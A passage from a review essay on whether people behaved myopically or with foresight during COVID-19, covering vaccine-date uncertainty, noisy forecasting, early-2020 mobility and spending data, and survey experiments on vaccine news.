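Some of the uncertainty concerns the disease itself. In *The social value of information in times of epidemics*, Marlats, Ménager and Baril-Tremblay (2026) recall that COVID-19's fatality rate, contagiousness and share of infections without symptoms remained uncertain for months. But a myopic agent needs this information too. She gives up a fraction βηI/c of her normal exposure, so she has to know how easily the disease spreads, how bad it is and how many people have it. By 8 March 2020, US testing had probably detected between 1 and 35 in every 1,000 infections, so the same number of reported cases could correspond to levels of prevalence that differed by a factor of 35. Her distancing would vary by the same factor until she isolated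 completely.

A planner also needs to know her chance of catching the disease later. She can estimate this roughly without knowing when infections will peak. If R0 is between 2 and 3, no vaccine arrives, and people eventually return to normal life, between 50% and 94% of the population will catch the disease.

Government policy makes that range much wider. Ferguson and colleagues predicted that 81% of Americans would be infected if nobody responded to the epidemic, whereas about 20% had been infected a year later. If the dinner guest in March 2020 had thought these two outcomes equally likely, she would have put her chance of later infection at about 50%. By the simple formula for the fatalism effect, avoiding infection at the dinner would then be worth half the infection cost, compared with about a fifth if she had forecast 81% and four fifths if she had forecast 20%. Her estimate of this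 value could be badly wrong, but she needs only her chance of later infection to make it.

A myopic agent still has this problem even if she refuses to forecast, because she behaves exactly like a planner who is certain that she will face no risk after today. That is the most optimistic forecast possible, and a person who knows nothing about the future has no particular reason to hold it.

Other people's behaviour is perhaps the hardest thing to predict, but equilibrium models assume that everybody predicts it correctly. Buckley and Vladimirsky suspect that some people, perhaps most, do not make decisions on game-theoretic grounds. They cite evidence that people often disregard others' decisions when choosing whether to be vaccinated against seasonal flu.

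That evidence casts more doubt on whether people reason strategically than on whether they look ahead. Someone who gets a flu vaccination in October accepts a small inconvenience for protection over the winter, even if she never considers how many of her neighbours will do the same. Similarly, a person could accept a published epidemic forecast and plan around it without working out why other people would behave as it predicts.

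### A vaccine that may arrive on any day

In March 2020, nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive. The effect of such uncertainty on a planner can be calculated exactly, so it is a good test of the claim that people who cannot forecast do not plan.

Suppose that a perfect vaccine has the same small chance λ of arriving each day. The chance that it has not arrived t days from now is e^(−λt). A risk of infection on that day matters only if there is still no vaccine, so a planner multiplies the risk by this chance. The loss she can expect if she remains susceptible is

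L = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) ℓ(t) dt

where ℓ(t) is the loss that she would expect on day t, from illness and distancing together, if no vaccine had arrived by then. Someone who was sure that no vaccine would ever come, but who discounted the future at the rate λ, would use the same formula. Schnyder and colleagues show this equivalence for their own model, and describe any uncertainty about the date as a generalised form of discounting.

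If the mean wait is 540 days, λ is 1/540, or about 0.19% per day. An infection risk 90 days ahead keeps about 85% of its weight and a risk a year ahead keeps 51%, so a person who discounts at this rate is far from myopic. The mean wait would have to be about 30 days for the risk 90 days ahead to keep only 5% of its weight.

Because the vaccine does not cure people who are already ill, an infection caught today counts in full and only later infections count for less. This discounting weakens the fatalism effect and gives people more reason to keep their distance now.

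The worked example uses an infection cost of 50. We also assume that a person who avoids infection today has an 85% chance of catching the disease 90 days from now. For simplicity, we ignore what she would lose by distancing in the meantime.

| What she expects | Value of avoiding infection today | Exposure given up at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 7.5 | 2.3% |
| A vaccine in exactly 540 days | 7.5 | 2.3% |
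| A constant daily chance, with a mean wait of 540 days | 14.0 | 4.2% |
| A constant daily chance, with a mean wait of 60 days | 40.5 | 12.2% |
| A vaccine in exactly 60 days | 50.0 | 15.0% |

Mild discounting nearly doubles her distancing, because it shrinks a later loss that almost cancels the infection cost. The table also shows that an uncertain vaccine date makes her more careful when the expected date is too late to help her, since the vaccine might come early. It makes her less careful when the expected date is early enough to help, since the vaccine might come late.

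Schnyder and colleagues find both effects in equilibrium, where everyone's behaviour also changes the epidemic. In their example, people ignore a vaccine due in exactly 100 disease generations. If the vaccine instead has a constant chance of arriving, with the same mean wait, they keep somewhat more distance than they would without any vaccine, even after the expected date has passed.

When the mean wait is only 20 generations, people distance more the more precisely they know the date, but a rough idea is enough. In one case, the standard deviation is about 6 generations and behaviour is already close to that with a known date. For a disease that lasts ten days, that is a standard deviation of about two months on a mean wait of 200 days.

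In an earlier model, uncertainty about the vaccine date made almost no difference to people's behaviour. Schnyder and colleagues think this was because the vaccine was equally likely to arrive at any time and its expected date fell around the end of the epidemic. They recommend that governments publish vaccine schedules as early and clearly as possible.

### When a possible end date passes

Planners can also deal with a few possible end dates. *Partial health status observability and time horizon uncertainty in mean-field game epidemiological models* (Doebeli and Vladimirsky, 2026) simulates an epidemic that a vaccine ends on either day 150 or day 300. People know the probability of each date but learn which is correct only on day 150.

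To plan for the first 150 days, a person has to put a value on being healthy when day 150 arrives. If θ is the probability that the epidemic ends then, this value is

θ × (value if the epidemic ends) + (1 − θ) × (value if it continues)

She first works out the value of the second period by planning backward from day 300. She then uses the average to plan backward from day 150. The value of being infected on day 150 is an average of the same kind.

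The disease lasts about ten days, and those who recover are immune for 90 days on average. During that time they can see other people without risk, which Doebeli and Vladimirsky call the "silver lining" of an early infection. This immunity is less useful when the epidemic may end soon, so susceptible people reduce their contacts as day 150 approaches. If the vaccine does not arrive then, they suddenly increase their contacts, because immunity would again be useful for months and infections have fallen. The increase is larger when people had thought an early end more likely. In a second simulation with five possible dates, contacts jump each time a date passes without a vaccine.

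A myopic agent would not change her behaviour at these moments, since prevalence is the same just before and just after the news. Doebeli and Vladimirsky note that compliance with distancing advice has fallen when people realised an epidemic would last much longer than expected. They suggest the appeal of early immunity may be part of the reason, along with fatigue.

These planners lack information but can still plan by averaging over several forecasts, and their behaviour will then depend on all of them. The second step of the argument therefore does not follow logically. It could still be true of real people, because averaging takes more effort than following one forecast, and the models supply probabilities that nobody had in March 2020. Doebeli and Vladimirsky themselves write that people might "at best" share a known set of probabilities for the end date.

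### Learning how serious the epidemic is

Marlats and colleagues study uncertainty about the epidemic itself. Their agents do not know how many people were infected at the start, how contagious the disease is or how often it causes symptoms. They never see prevalence figures and observe only whether they have had symptoms themselves.

Each person starts with a probability for every possible epidemic and revises it as time passes. If she has been going out for weeks without falling ill, she considers a dangerous epidemic less likely. She also considers it more likely that she is one of the people who never develop symptoms, and that she may have had the disease without noticing. She then chooses how active to be by comparing today's loss from isolation with today's expected loss from infection.

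In the main illustration, the mild and the severe epidemic differ only in how many people have the disease at the start, about 3% of the population in the mild one and about 17% in the severe one. If people know that the epidemic is mild, prevalence falls from the first day and never rises. If it is mild but people think there is a 75% chance that it is severe, prevalence has two peaks.

The second peak comes from a mistake about immunity. People who believe the epidemic is severe isolate strongly at first. They expect it to pass quickly because so many people would already have caught the disease, so after about 70 days they are more active than they would be if they knew the truth. But the epidemic is actually mild, and most people are still susceptible at that point, partly because of the early isolation, so infections begin to rise again. Marlats and colleagues prove that this can happen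 even when prevalence would fall steadily if everyone knew the facts. Mistaken beliefs can therefore cause repeated waves among myopic agents, as can delayed reactions and sudden changes in the cost of distancing.

Telling people the truth shifts activity between the early and late parts of the epidemic, so its effect on deaths depends on when the vaccine arrives. In the simulations, people who learn that the epidemic is mild go out more at the start. This increases deaths if the vaccine comes on day 100 but reduces them if it comes on day 500. The opposite holds when people learn that the epidemic is severe. Averaged over the mild and severe epidemics, telling the truth always raises people's own payoffs, although it sometimes slightly increases deaths.

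The agents in this model are both uncertain and myopic, but Marlats and colleagues assume the myopia separately, so the model doesn't support the argument from uncertainty. For each possible epidemic, the agents can calculate how prevalence must have developed since the first day. They could use the same equations to calculate next month's prevalence, and average it over the possible epidemics in the same way. They ignore the future only because Marlats and colleagues assume that they do, which keeps the analysis manageable. Under this assumption, the date a vaccine arrives, known or unknown, has no effect on how people behave before then, although it does affect how many of them die.

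### Noisy forecasts that look like impatience

So far, the planners have acted on their average forecast without doubting its quality. Real people may trust a forecast for next week more than one for next year. Gabaix and Laibson (2022) show in *Myopia and Discounting* that this can make a perfectly patient person behave as if she were impatient. Their result is the best defence of the argument that uncertainty makes people short-sighted, because it does not require people to stop planning.

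In their model, a person tries to imagine how good or bad a future event will be. Her estimate is correct on average but contains random error, and the variance of the error grows with the time until the event. She also has a prior expectation μ, based on what events of this kind are usually like. A sensible person combines the two. If u is the true value of an event t days ahead, her expectation is on average

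μ + D(t)(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

The parameter α is the variance of the error for one day ahead divided by the variance of such events in general. If μ is zero, the agent reacts to an event t days ahead as if it mattered only D(t) times as much as the same event today. But she has no preference for the present, and would react fully if she could see the future clearly.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would mean a loss of 4, and changing course now would mean a loss of 2. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and from far away she can hardly judge the size of this one. If the variance of her error is nine times the variance among potholes, she will on average expect a loss of 1.3 from hitting it. Because this is less than 2, she drives on and hits it. An observer who knew the pothole's size might think that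 she did not care about the next few seconds.

A researcher who looks back at March 2020 is in that observer's position. She knows how many people later fell ill, but the people she studies did not know this at the time. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who ignores this difference would estimate D(t) as if it were a genuine discount function.

Their model is not about epidemics, and its implications for distancing are less obvious than those for the driver. In an epidemic game, the later harm from an infection caught today is a reason to stay at home, but the prospect of catching the disease later anyway is a reason to go out. If people underestimate both, whether they become more or less cautious depends on which they underestimate more.

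In the worked example, α is 0.1 per day and the prior expectation of any loss is zero. To the noisy forecaster, an illness that begins at once and lasts ten days on average counts for about 30 instead of 50. An 85% chance of the same illness in 90 days counts for about 4 instead of 42.5. Avoiding infection today therefore seems to her to be worth about 26, when it is really worth 7.5. This makes her more than three times as careful as a planner with perfect foresight, even though she gives immediate illness less weight.

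The result would change with a different prior expectation, because noise pulls people's estimates towards μ, which need not be zero. Someone who remembers only outbreaks that died out quickly will underestimate a distant danger, but someone who has lived through a terrible epidemic may overestimate it, and will think it worse the more distant it is. Gabaix and Laibson call a related pattern "anti-discounting", in which an event seems more important the further away it is.

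### Present bias and the belief that nothing will change

Noisy forecasts are easy to confuse with present bias, a preference for immediate rewards over rewards at any later time. A present-biased person might give both tomorrow and next year 70% of the weight they give today. The table compares the weights a person gives to an equally bad event at different times.

| | 7 days ahead | 90 days ahead | 365 days ahead |
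|---|---|---|---|
| Constant daily chance of a vaccine, mean wait 540 days | 99% | 85% | 51% |
| Noisy forecasts, with α = 0.1 per day and μ = 0 | 59% | 10% | 3% |
| Present bias, with 70% for every later date | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Constant-conditions forecast without discounting | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both present bias and noisy forecasts can make people change their minds. Suppose a dinner would give someone a pleasure of 1, and skipping it would give her a benefit of 1.5 ten days after the dinner. If she is a noisy forecaster with an α of 0.1, then thirty days before the dinner she values the pleasure at 0.25 and the benefit at 0.30, so she intends to stay at home. On the evening of the dinner, she values the pleasure at 1 and the benefit at 0.75, so she goes.

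A present-biased person could make the same two choices. If she knew about her bias, she might ask her friends a month earlier not to let her come. The noisy forecaster would never do this, because she expects to judge the dinner better on the day than she can now. Gabaix and Laibson point out that in most experiments people have only a weak desire to restrict their own later choices, and will pay little or nothing to do so. This fits their model, but also present-biased people who do not know that they are biased.

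The difference matters for policy because better information about the future course of the epidemic should change the behaviour of someone with noisy forecasts. It would have less effect on a person who fully understands the danger but still puts immediate enjoyment, such as dinner out tonight, ahead of avoiding it.

Sometimes the weights do not distinguish the two. If every future date is equally hard to foresee, Gabaix and Laibson's formula gives them all the same weight, exactly as in the third row of the table.

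A person who forecasts that conditions will stay constant makes another kind of mistake, giving the future its full weight but predicting it wrongly.

Early in an epidemic, such a person may behave much like a myopic agent. In the worked example, when prevalence is 0.1%, someone who expects it to stay there for a year puts her risk of infection over that year at about 10%. She therefore values avoiding infection today at about 45, while a myopic agent values it at 50. But when prevalence is 4%, she thinks a year of normal life would almost certainly lead to infection, so she sees hardly any point in avoiding it today, while the myopic agent still values avoiding it at 50.

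Noisy forecasts can push people towards assuming that current conditions will continue. In an extension of their model, Gabaix and Laibson let people use the present value of something as a clue to its future value. The harder the future is to imagine, the more people rely on the present. This is sensible for things that change slowly but not for an epidemic that doubles every three and a half days, though people who misjudge how fast exponential growth is may still do it.

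### Whether short-sightedness fades with knowledge

If uncertainty makes people short-sighted, they should become less so as they learn more. Gabaix and Laibson predict this for their own model, saying that people should act more patiently when they have experience of a subject, more time to think or a lot at stake. As evidence, they cite a study in which people procrastinated less as they gained experience of a task. In another, monkeys discounted rewards at 10% per second in an unfamiliar computer task but very little when the task resembled a search for food.

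After a few months of an epidemic, people know more about the illness, have seen infections rise and fall, and may have news of vaccine trials. The high stakes should also encourage them to think ahead, even at the start. Early uncertainty is therefore a reason to use myopic agents for the first weeks or months, but it does not justify keeping them until the epidemic is over, as many models do.

Some of the uncertainty lasts longer. Knowledge of the disease tends to accumulate, but a new variant can make some of it outdated. Governments can change their policies at any time, and people's willingness to follow them may change too. Foresight might therefore improve quickly for the course of an illness but only slowly for the course of the epidemic.

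This learning would be hard to see in behavioural data. If people begin to consider their later risk of infection while no vaccine is in sight, the fatalism effect grows stronger and they keep less distance at the same prevalence, which looks like fatigue. News that a vaccine is only weeks away would have the opposite effect.

### Which kind of myopia the argument supports

Uncertainty about the epidemic gives people no reason to ignore the later course of their own illness. In early 2020, someone who had no idea how the epidemic would look the following winter could still know that an infection might put her in hospital within weeks. Uncertainty therefore does not justify modelling agents with a discount factor of zero if the harm of an infection comes after the current period.

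Modellers nevertheless call such agents "myopic" too. In Doebeli and Vladimirsky's comparison case, people with "myopic" contact rates ignore the risk of infection and live normally throughout. Prevalence peaks at 60%, compared with 31% when people plan ahead, and 3.2% of the population dies instead of 2.5%. A myopic agent with a high fixed infection cost would respond very differently to the same disease.

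The argument fits that second agent better, since she takes her own illness seriously and ignores only the future of the epidemic. But the modeller still can't tell from her uncertainty how large her fixed infection cost should be. A modeller who sets it at the full harm of the illness assumes that she expects no further risk. A fixed cost of half that size would better describe the dinner guest who gave herself a 50% chance of later infection and had no idea when it might happen. She would respond to current prevalence by the same formula as a myopic agent, but only half as strongly, until she learned something that changed her estimate.

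## When people began to keep their distance in early 2020

In mid-March 2020, only a small fraction of Americans were infected. A myopic agent who knew this would have had little reason to stay at home. If people withdrew from public life anyway, they may have been thinking about the months ahead.

Foresight alone gives a selfish person no extra reason to act early. If a planner and a myopic agent both know the true prevalence and fear the illness equally, the planner will be no more careful, because she knows she may catch the disease later anyway. Early caution is therefore hard to explain whether people are assumed to be myopic or forward-looking.

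### How early people acted

In Britain, the first evidence comes from polls by YouGov and Imperial College London that began on 1 March 2020. Di Guilmi and colleagues show that Britons began to avoid public places, stay away from work and wear protective gear before the government imposed measures on 23 March. The polls rely on people's own reports of what they did, and some may have been following official advice, though it was not mandatory.

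Farboodi and colleagues track where people went using Google's phone location data, which compare each day with a baseline from 3 January to 6 February. The US government declared a national emergency on 13 March. Over the following week, activity fell by an average of 34 percentage points in shops and places of recreation, 29 points in workplaces and 27 points at transit stations. Hardly any Americans were under stay-at-home orders yet. The orders spread across half the country the next week, but the three measures fell by only another 10 to 12 points. Activity began to recover after Easter, on 12 April, and the trend did not change when some states eased their orders.

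Activity also began to fall around 13 March in Oslo, Copenhagen, Chicago and Stockholm, despite their very different policies. Norway locked down on 12 March and Denmark on 13 March, Illinois ordered people to stay at home from 21 March, and Sweden imposed few restrictions. Activity fell fastest in Oslo and Copenhagen. After the Illinois order, activity in Chicago fell to a similar level, noticeably below Stockholm's. The orders therefore had some effect, but they don't explain why activity began to fall.

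Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, measured the effect of orders more precisely. They used phone data from the company SafeGraph to track customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses from 1 March to 16 May. Visits fell by about 60%. Simply comparing weeks with and without a local order is misleading, because a frightening outbreak can both keep people at home and lead officials to issue an order. In that comparison, visits are about half as high under an order.

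Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work), but in counties with different rules. Illinois, for example, issued its order on 20 March, while neighbouring Wisconsin waited until the following week. Orders explain only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits. The estimate is almost the same whether the neighbouring county issued its order later or never issued one. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5%, roughly reversing the original effect.

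The comparison cannot measure the effect of anything that affected a whole commuting zone at once, such as the national emergency. The remaining 53 points therefore include the effects of every other influence on people's behaviour, such as employers sending their staff home.

Fear of infection was probably a large part of why people kept their distance in early 2020. Customers avoided the busiest shops most, and visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. Taken at face value, this second pattern implies that the rise in local deaths accounted for a fall in visits of about 30%, half of the total fall.

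Spending data from Scandinavia show a similar pattern. The University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020) summarises a study by Adam Sheridan and three co-authors, who used customers' transactions at a large bank. Denmark and Sweden had similar early outbreaks, but only Denmark imposed significant restrictions. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden (95% confidence interval 24% to 26%) and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark.

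The effect of the Danish restrictions depended on age. Young adults in Denmark cut their spending around 10% more than young Swedes did, whereas older Danes cut theirs around 5% less than older Swedes. Sheridan and his co-authors think the restrictions reduced infections and so made it safer for older people to go out. If so, older people were responding to their current risk, as both myopic agents and planners would.

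### How well a forward-looking model fits

This evidence shows that most early distancing was voluntary, but people can distance voluntarily without looking far ahead. Farboodi and colleagues compare American behaviour with a model in which people plan ahead and forecast the epidemic correctly.

These planners do not know whether they are infected until they recover. They discount the future by 5% per year and expect a perfect cure, which has the same chance of arriving each day and takes 1.5 years on average. An infection has a 0.62% chance of killing them, and they value avoiding death at about $3.9 million, so an infection costs them about $24,000 on average. R0 is 3.1, and about 0.005% of the population is infected on 13 March, a figure chosen to match the 51 deaths reported by then.

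Farboodi and colleagues took the infection cost from other research instead of fitting it to the activity data, so the comparison is a real test of the model. Without any government orders, the planners reduce their activity by up to 40%, while measures of American activity fell by 40% to 50%. The predicted fall is therefore about the right size.

A model with myopic agents would also have predicted that activity would fall by about 40%. In this model, infected people cut their activity as much as susceptible people do, because nobody can tell which group they are in. If activity is a fraction A of normal and S is the susceptible share of the population, the reproduction number is R0 × A² × S. With an R0 of 3.1 and S close to one early on, infections stop growing once A falls to 1/√3.1, or about 57% of normal. People have no reason to become more careful once infections stop rising, so activity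 falls no further, whether or not they plan ahead.

To check this, we can give myopic agents the same payoffs and the same infection cost. In the model's units, an infection costs 197 and the payoff from activity is log A − A + 1. With a transmission rate of 0.443 per day, a myopic agent chooses A so that

1/A − 1 = 197 × 0.443 × A × I

The table compares the planners with these myopic agents. The figures for myopic agents are rough calculations from this formula.

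| | Planners | Myopic agents | American data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in activity from 13 to 20 March | 1.6% | About 3% | About 30% |
| Time until activity is about 30% lower | 4 weeks | About 3.5 weeks | 1 week |
| Largest fall in activity | 40% | About 41% | 40% to 50% |
| Peak prevalence | 2.6% | About 1.4% | |

Neither kind of agent reacts nearly as fast as Americans did. The planners are slightly slower than the short-sighted agents because of the fatalism effect. At the start, each planner can expect to lose $12,700 over the epidemic, so avoiding infection is worth only about $11,000 to them, less than half the infection cost.

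The planners also suffer many more deaths than Americans did. By 1 July, 1,925,000 people would have died if nobody had changed their behaviour, and 564,000 if everyone had acted like the planners. The actual number was 129,000. Farboodi and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two figures to altruism and government orders.

A higher infection cost would make either kind of agent react sooner. Carnehl and colleagues give their myopic agents an infection cost equal to more than seven years of full isolation. If their model started with the same number of infections on 13 March, these agents would cut their exposure by about 20% within a week. The early fall in activity therefore depends far more on how much people wanted to avoid infection than on how far ahead they looked.

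### Models in which people react to current danger

Other models leave out planning and let people respond directly to the latest numbers. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, fitted models to COVID-19 deaths in 30 US locations from March to July 2020. Their baseline model keeps transmission constant. In three others, transmission falls as deaths rise, following an exponential formula, a "rational" one or a mixture of the two. "Rational" here means that the formula is a ratio, not that people optimise.

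Each of the three behavioural models fitted the deaths better than the baseline in at least 28 of the 30 locations. Ignoring behaviour also distorted the baseline's estimates. Its estimate of how contagious the disease was came out lower than the other models' estimates because it included the effect of people's caution. Yet the baseline predicted more infections in total, since only growing immunity could slow the epidemic in that model.

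These results are strong evidence that behaviour changed in response to the epidemic. They do not show that people ignored the future, because the rival model included no one who planned ahead, only people who never changed their behaviour. The United States had reported only 51 deaths by 13 March, and a good fit to deaths over several months does not explain why activity fell so sharply in the following week.

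Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, tested whether such models can also make forecasts. In their model, people gradually switch between following distancing advice and ignoring it, depending on which currently has the higher payoff. The payoffs depend on prevalence and on how many others follow the advice. They estimated the payoffs from hospital data for Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona during the first year of the pandemic, assuming that about 7% of infected people go to hospital about nine days later.

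They then compared forecasts from the model that allows for behaviour with those from a model in which transmission changes only with the seasons. With 120 days of data, allowing for behaviour reduced the typical error in Texas, California and Arizona by 34% to 56% for 60-day forecasts and by 31% to 50% for 90-day forecasts. In Colorado, the two models did about equally well over 60 days, and the seasonal model was slightly better over 90.

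The model may forecast well without correctly identifying people's motives. Hong and colleagues also tested their method on artificial epidemics, for which they knew the true payoffs. In two of the six scenarios, the model matched the course of infections almost perfectly, but the total error in its payoff estimates was large: about two thirds of the true values in one scenario and nearly nine tenths in the other.

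The estimates from real data also changed with the number of days included. With 90 days of data from California, ignoring the advice appeared to be a reasonable choice at high prevalence if everyone else ignored it. With 120 days, following the advice appeared to be better whatever others did. The model does not represent government orders separately, so changes in policy may have affected the estimates.

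Some later evidence fits a purely myopic response less well. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports a follow-up to Goolsbee and Syverson's work, which found that recent local deaths reduced customer visits in the summer of 2020, but that the cumulative death toll mattered more in a later period. Someone who died months ago cannot infect anyone today, so a myopic agent with a fixed infection cost should ignore that death. But people may have used the total to judge how dangerous the disease was, which would not require them to plan ahead.

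### Why reproduction numbers stayed near one

After the first wave, infections in many places neither surged again nor quickly disappeared. Farboodi and colleagues examined two sets of estimates of the reproduction number, one based on deaths in 87 countries, states and cities and the other on test results in every US state and the District of Columbia. They followed each place for 60 days from the day its reproduction number first fell below one. In the estimates based on test results, the number stayed close to one everywhere. The estimates based on deaths varied more, but their median followed the model closely.

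The planners' reproduction number never falls below 0.935, so with infections that last seven days on average, prevalence falls by at most about 6% per week.

Gans (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of R = 1*, explains that people go out less when infections rise, which slows the spread, and go out more when infections fall, which speeds it up again. If the number of susceptible people stayed the same, prevalence would settle at the level where each infected person infects exactly one other.

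In reality, the number of susceptible people falls, so the reproduction number has to be slightly below one after the peak. The difference is small when few people are infected. If prevalence is 0.5% and an infection lasts a week, about 0.5% of the population catches the disease each week, and people need to change their behaviour only slightly to compensate.

Gans starts with forward-looking agents, but the same explanation works for people who don't look ahead, as long as they become more careful when prevalence rises. In the worked example with myopic agents, the reproduction number is about 0.96 when 30% of people have caught the disease. A government that tightens its rules when infections rise and relaxes them when they fall can produce the same pattern. Under the best policy in Farboodi and colleagues' model, the reproduction number never falls below 0.996 after the peak.

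Gans calls his assumption of a fixed number of susceptible people a shortcut. He cites Toxvaerd's 2020 result for forward-looking agents to show that a full model can also keep the reproduction number at exactly one, but McAdams later reported that this result was an error. With forward-looking agents, prevalence would slowly fall, but estimates of the reproduction number are too imprecise to distinguish a slow fall from constant prevalence.

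### Undercounted infections and exaggerated fears

Testing missed most early infections, so people who relied on reported cases would have underestimated the danger. This makes early caution harder to explain, unless people guessed that there were many more infections than reported. Undercounting usually reduces caution. When people in a simulation by Di Guilmi and colleagues perceive only half of new infections during the first 115 days, they are less careful at first, and infections peak noticeably higher.

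Undercounting may also have led modellers to underestimate how dangerous March 2020 was. Farboodi and colleagues estimated infections from deaths, using a model in which people die after being infected for a week on average. Fatal cases usually take longer. If the average were three weeks and infections were growing by 30% per day, prevalence on 13 March would have been about 0.35% instead of 0.005%. Myopic agents with the infection cost in the model would then have cut their activity by 20% at once and by about 30% within a week, roughly as Americans did. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that people somehow knew the true prevalence, but it shows that early caution does not require a long planning horizon.

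Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated the risk because data were scarce and rumours were common. The overestimate would have to be large. On 20 March, prevalence in their model is about 0.04%. To cut her activity by 30%, a myopic agent would have to believe it was about 0.7%, some 17 times as high. She would behave the same way if she knew the true prevalence but thought infection was 17 times as bad, at a cost of about $400,000.

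This explanation doesn't require foresight either, and it works less well if people are forward-looking. If avoiding infection is worth less than half the infection cost to a planner, she would have to overestimate prevalence by a factor of about 35. If she also overestimated her chance of catching the disease later, she would be even less careful.

### News from Italy

Activity fell at almost the same time across the United States, although some states had far more infections than others. This suggests that Americans were reacting to something they all heard about, not just to local conditions. The declaration of the emergency was one such event. News from northern Italy, where hospitals were already under severe pressure, may have been another. The timing alone cannot show how much each mattered.

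News from Italy may have changed people's behaviour by convincing them that the illness was worse than they had thought, which raises the infection cost for both myopic and forward-looking agents. It may also have made them suspect that the virus was already spreading unnoticed near their homes, a present risk that matters to myopic agents too.

Or people may have seen Italy as a forecast of their own country a few weeks later. This foresight does not necessarily make a selfish person more careful today. If she expects to catch the disease next month, when hospitals are full, she may be better off catching it now, while there are still beds. The forecast gives her a reason to stay at home only if an infection caught today would put her in hospital after the beds have run out, or if she thinks she can avoid infection later. In the first case, she needs to look only a few weeks ahead.

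### Concern for other people

People may also have stayed at home to protect others. In *Endogenous social distancing and its underappreciated impact on the epidemic curve*, Gosak, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) studied contacts in the United Kingdom during the influenza seasons of 2012 and 2013, when no noteworthy government policy limited them. As flu became more common, both healthy people and those already sick had fewer contacts. The sick could no longer be trying to avoid infection, so Gosak and colleagues conclude that they cared about the health of others. Because COVID-19 was a greater threat than influenza, this concern may have been stronger in 2020.

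How far ahead a person must look for this explanation to work depends on how many of the later infections she counts. Suppose she values other people's health as much as her own, but counts only herself and those she would infect directly. An infection caught today would harm her and about three others, and she may already be infected and pass the virus on today. Her motive for caution is then about five times as strong as a selfish myopic agent's. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, she would reduce her activity by about 2% on 13 March and 14% a week later. This considerable response requires her to look only a few weeks ahead.

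Farboodi and colleagues note that altruism could bring people's behaviour closer to the best policy for society, which cuts activity by 39% immediately. So few people are infected on 13 March that, by their formula, such a large cut makes sense only if preventing one infection is worth more than 100 times the harm of the infection itself. It can be worth that much because an early infection leads to a long chain of others, some of which a cure might have prevented. A person would need to think many months ahead to reach this conclusion on her own. She could also follow a simple moral rule, such as "don't spread the virus", without working out the consequences.

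### Orders that people expected

In mid-March, many people could see lockdowns coming. Preparing for one requires foresight, but usually only of days or weeks. Farboodi and colleagues mention in passing that visits to grocery stores surged at that time as people stocked up. This is perhaps the clearest sign of planning in the mobility data, because someone who cared only about the present would not buy next week's food in a crowded shop. The surge shows that people expected to stay at home or feared shortages, but it doesn't show that they had forecast infections for the coming year.

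Expected orders are a less obvious explanation for the fall in other activities. People who expect restaurants to close next week may hurry to eat out while they can. Goolsbee and Syverson found no sign of increased visits in the week before local orders took effect. Some people may still have started staying at home early because they knew an order was coming. But spending also fell by a quarter in Sweden, where the government imposed few restrictions, so expected orders are unlikely to be the main explanation.

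### Fitting both kinds of agent to the same data

A model with forward-looking agents and a model with myopic agents can each fit data from the spring of 2020 reasonably well. To choose between them, researchers would have to fit both to the same data and see which better predicted later behaviour. Farboodi and colleagues instead check one forward-looking model against activity data, while Pant and colleagues and Hong and colleagues compare reactive models with models in which people do not react at all. Hong and colleagues warn that different descriptions of behaviour can fit the same data about equally well. They also cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. Of these models, 68% were calibrated to real data, but only 25% were used to make forecasts that researchers then compared with what happened.

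Estimating a discount factor would be a more direct test, since it would measure how much weight people give to the future. Farboodi and colleagues assume both their 5% annual discount rate and the expected wait for a cure. To estimate these from activity, a researcher would first need to know how much people feared the illness, because on 13 March a planner with an infection cost of $24,000 behaves the same way as a myopic agent with an infection cost of $11,000.

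The two models would diverge only once a large epidemic had lowered the planner's risk of future infection, making her more careful at the same prevalence. Only about a fifth of Americans caught the virus in the first year, and far fewer had by June 2020. A planner's motive would hardly have changed by then, so even a study that fitted both models to the spring of 2020 might have found little difference.

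## What surveys and experiments show about looking ahead

Forward-looking and short-sighted agents would have behaved so similarly in the spring of 2020 that researchers can hardly distinguish them using records of where people went. Surveys and experiments can test foresight more directly because researchers can change what some people expect and compare them with others.

### News that a vaccine is coming

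Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces social distancing*, ran a large survey experiment with a representative sample. Giving people information about the safety, effectiveness and availability of COVID-19 vaccines made them less willing to keep their distance, follow hygiene guidelines and stay at home. The experiment measured stated willingness, not what people actually did. Good news about vaccines also made people expect a faster return to normal life.

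A selfish planner who expects a vaccine sooner should become more careful, and a myopic agent should not react. The result seems to contradict both models, but the news also covered the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, which may have made the disease itself seem less threatening.

The more likely the planner thought she was to catch the disease later without a vaccine, the more its perceived harm would have to fall before good vaccine news left her less careful. In the worked example, the infection cost is 50 and a possible later infection is 90 days away. If the news cuts her mean expected wait for a vaccine from 540 days to 60, and she had an 85% chance of later infection without one, the value of avoiding infection today rises from 14.0 to 40.5. The illness would have to seem about 65% less harmful to cancel that rise. If her chance of later infection was only 20%, the value rises from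 41.5 to 47.8, and a 13% fall in perceived harm is enough. A small loss of fear could therefore hide the planner's response in a population where most people expect to escape infection anyway.

British focus groups partly support this explanation. The research for *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* was under way when Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020 that their vaccine was 90% effective. In the five groups that met afterwards, participants talked about the vaccine making COVID-19 seem less dangerous, and one said that the pandemic was losing its "fear factor". They nearly always expected other people to relax, and nobody said the news would make them less careful themselves.

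People may also have confused a vaccine with a cure, and a planner who expects a cure has less reason to avoid infection. Or they may have been thinking partly of the months after their own vaccination, when even a perfect planner would go out more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change only the expected vaccine date and ask what people will do before it.

### Restrictions that last longer than expected

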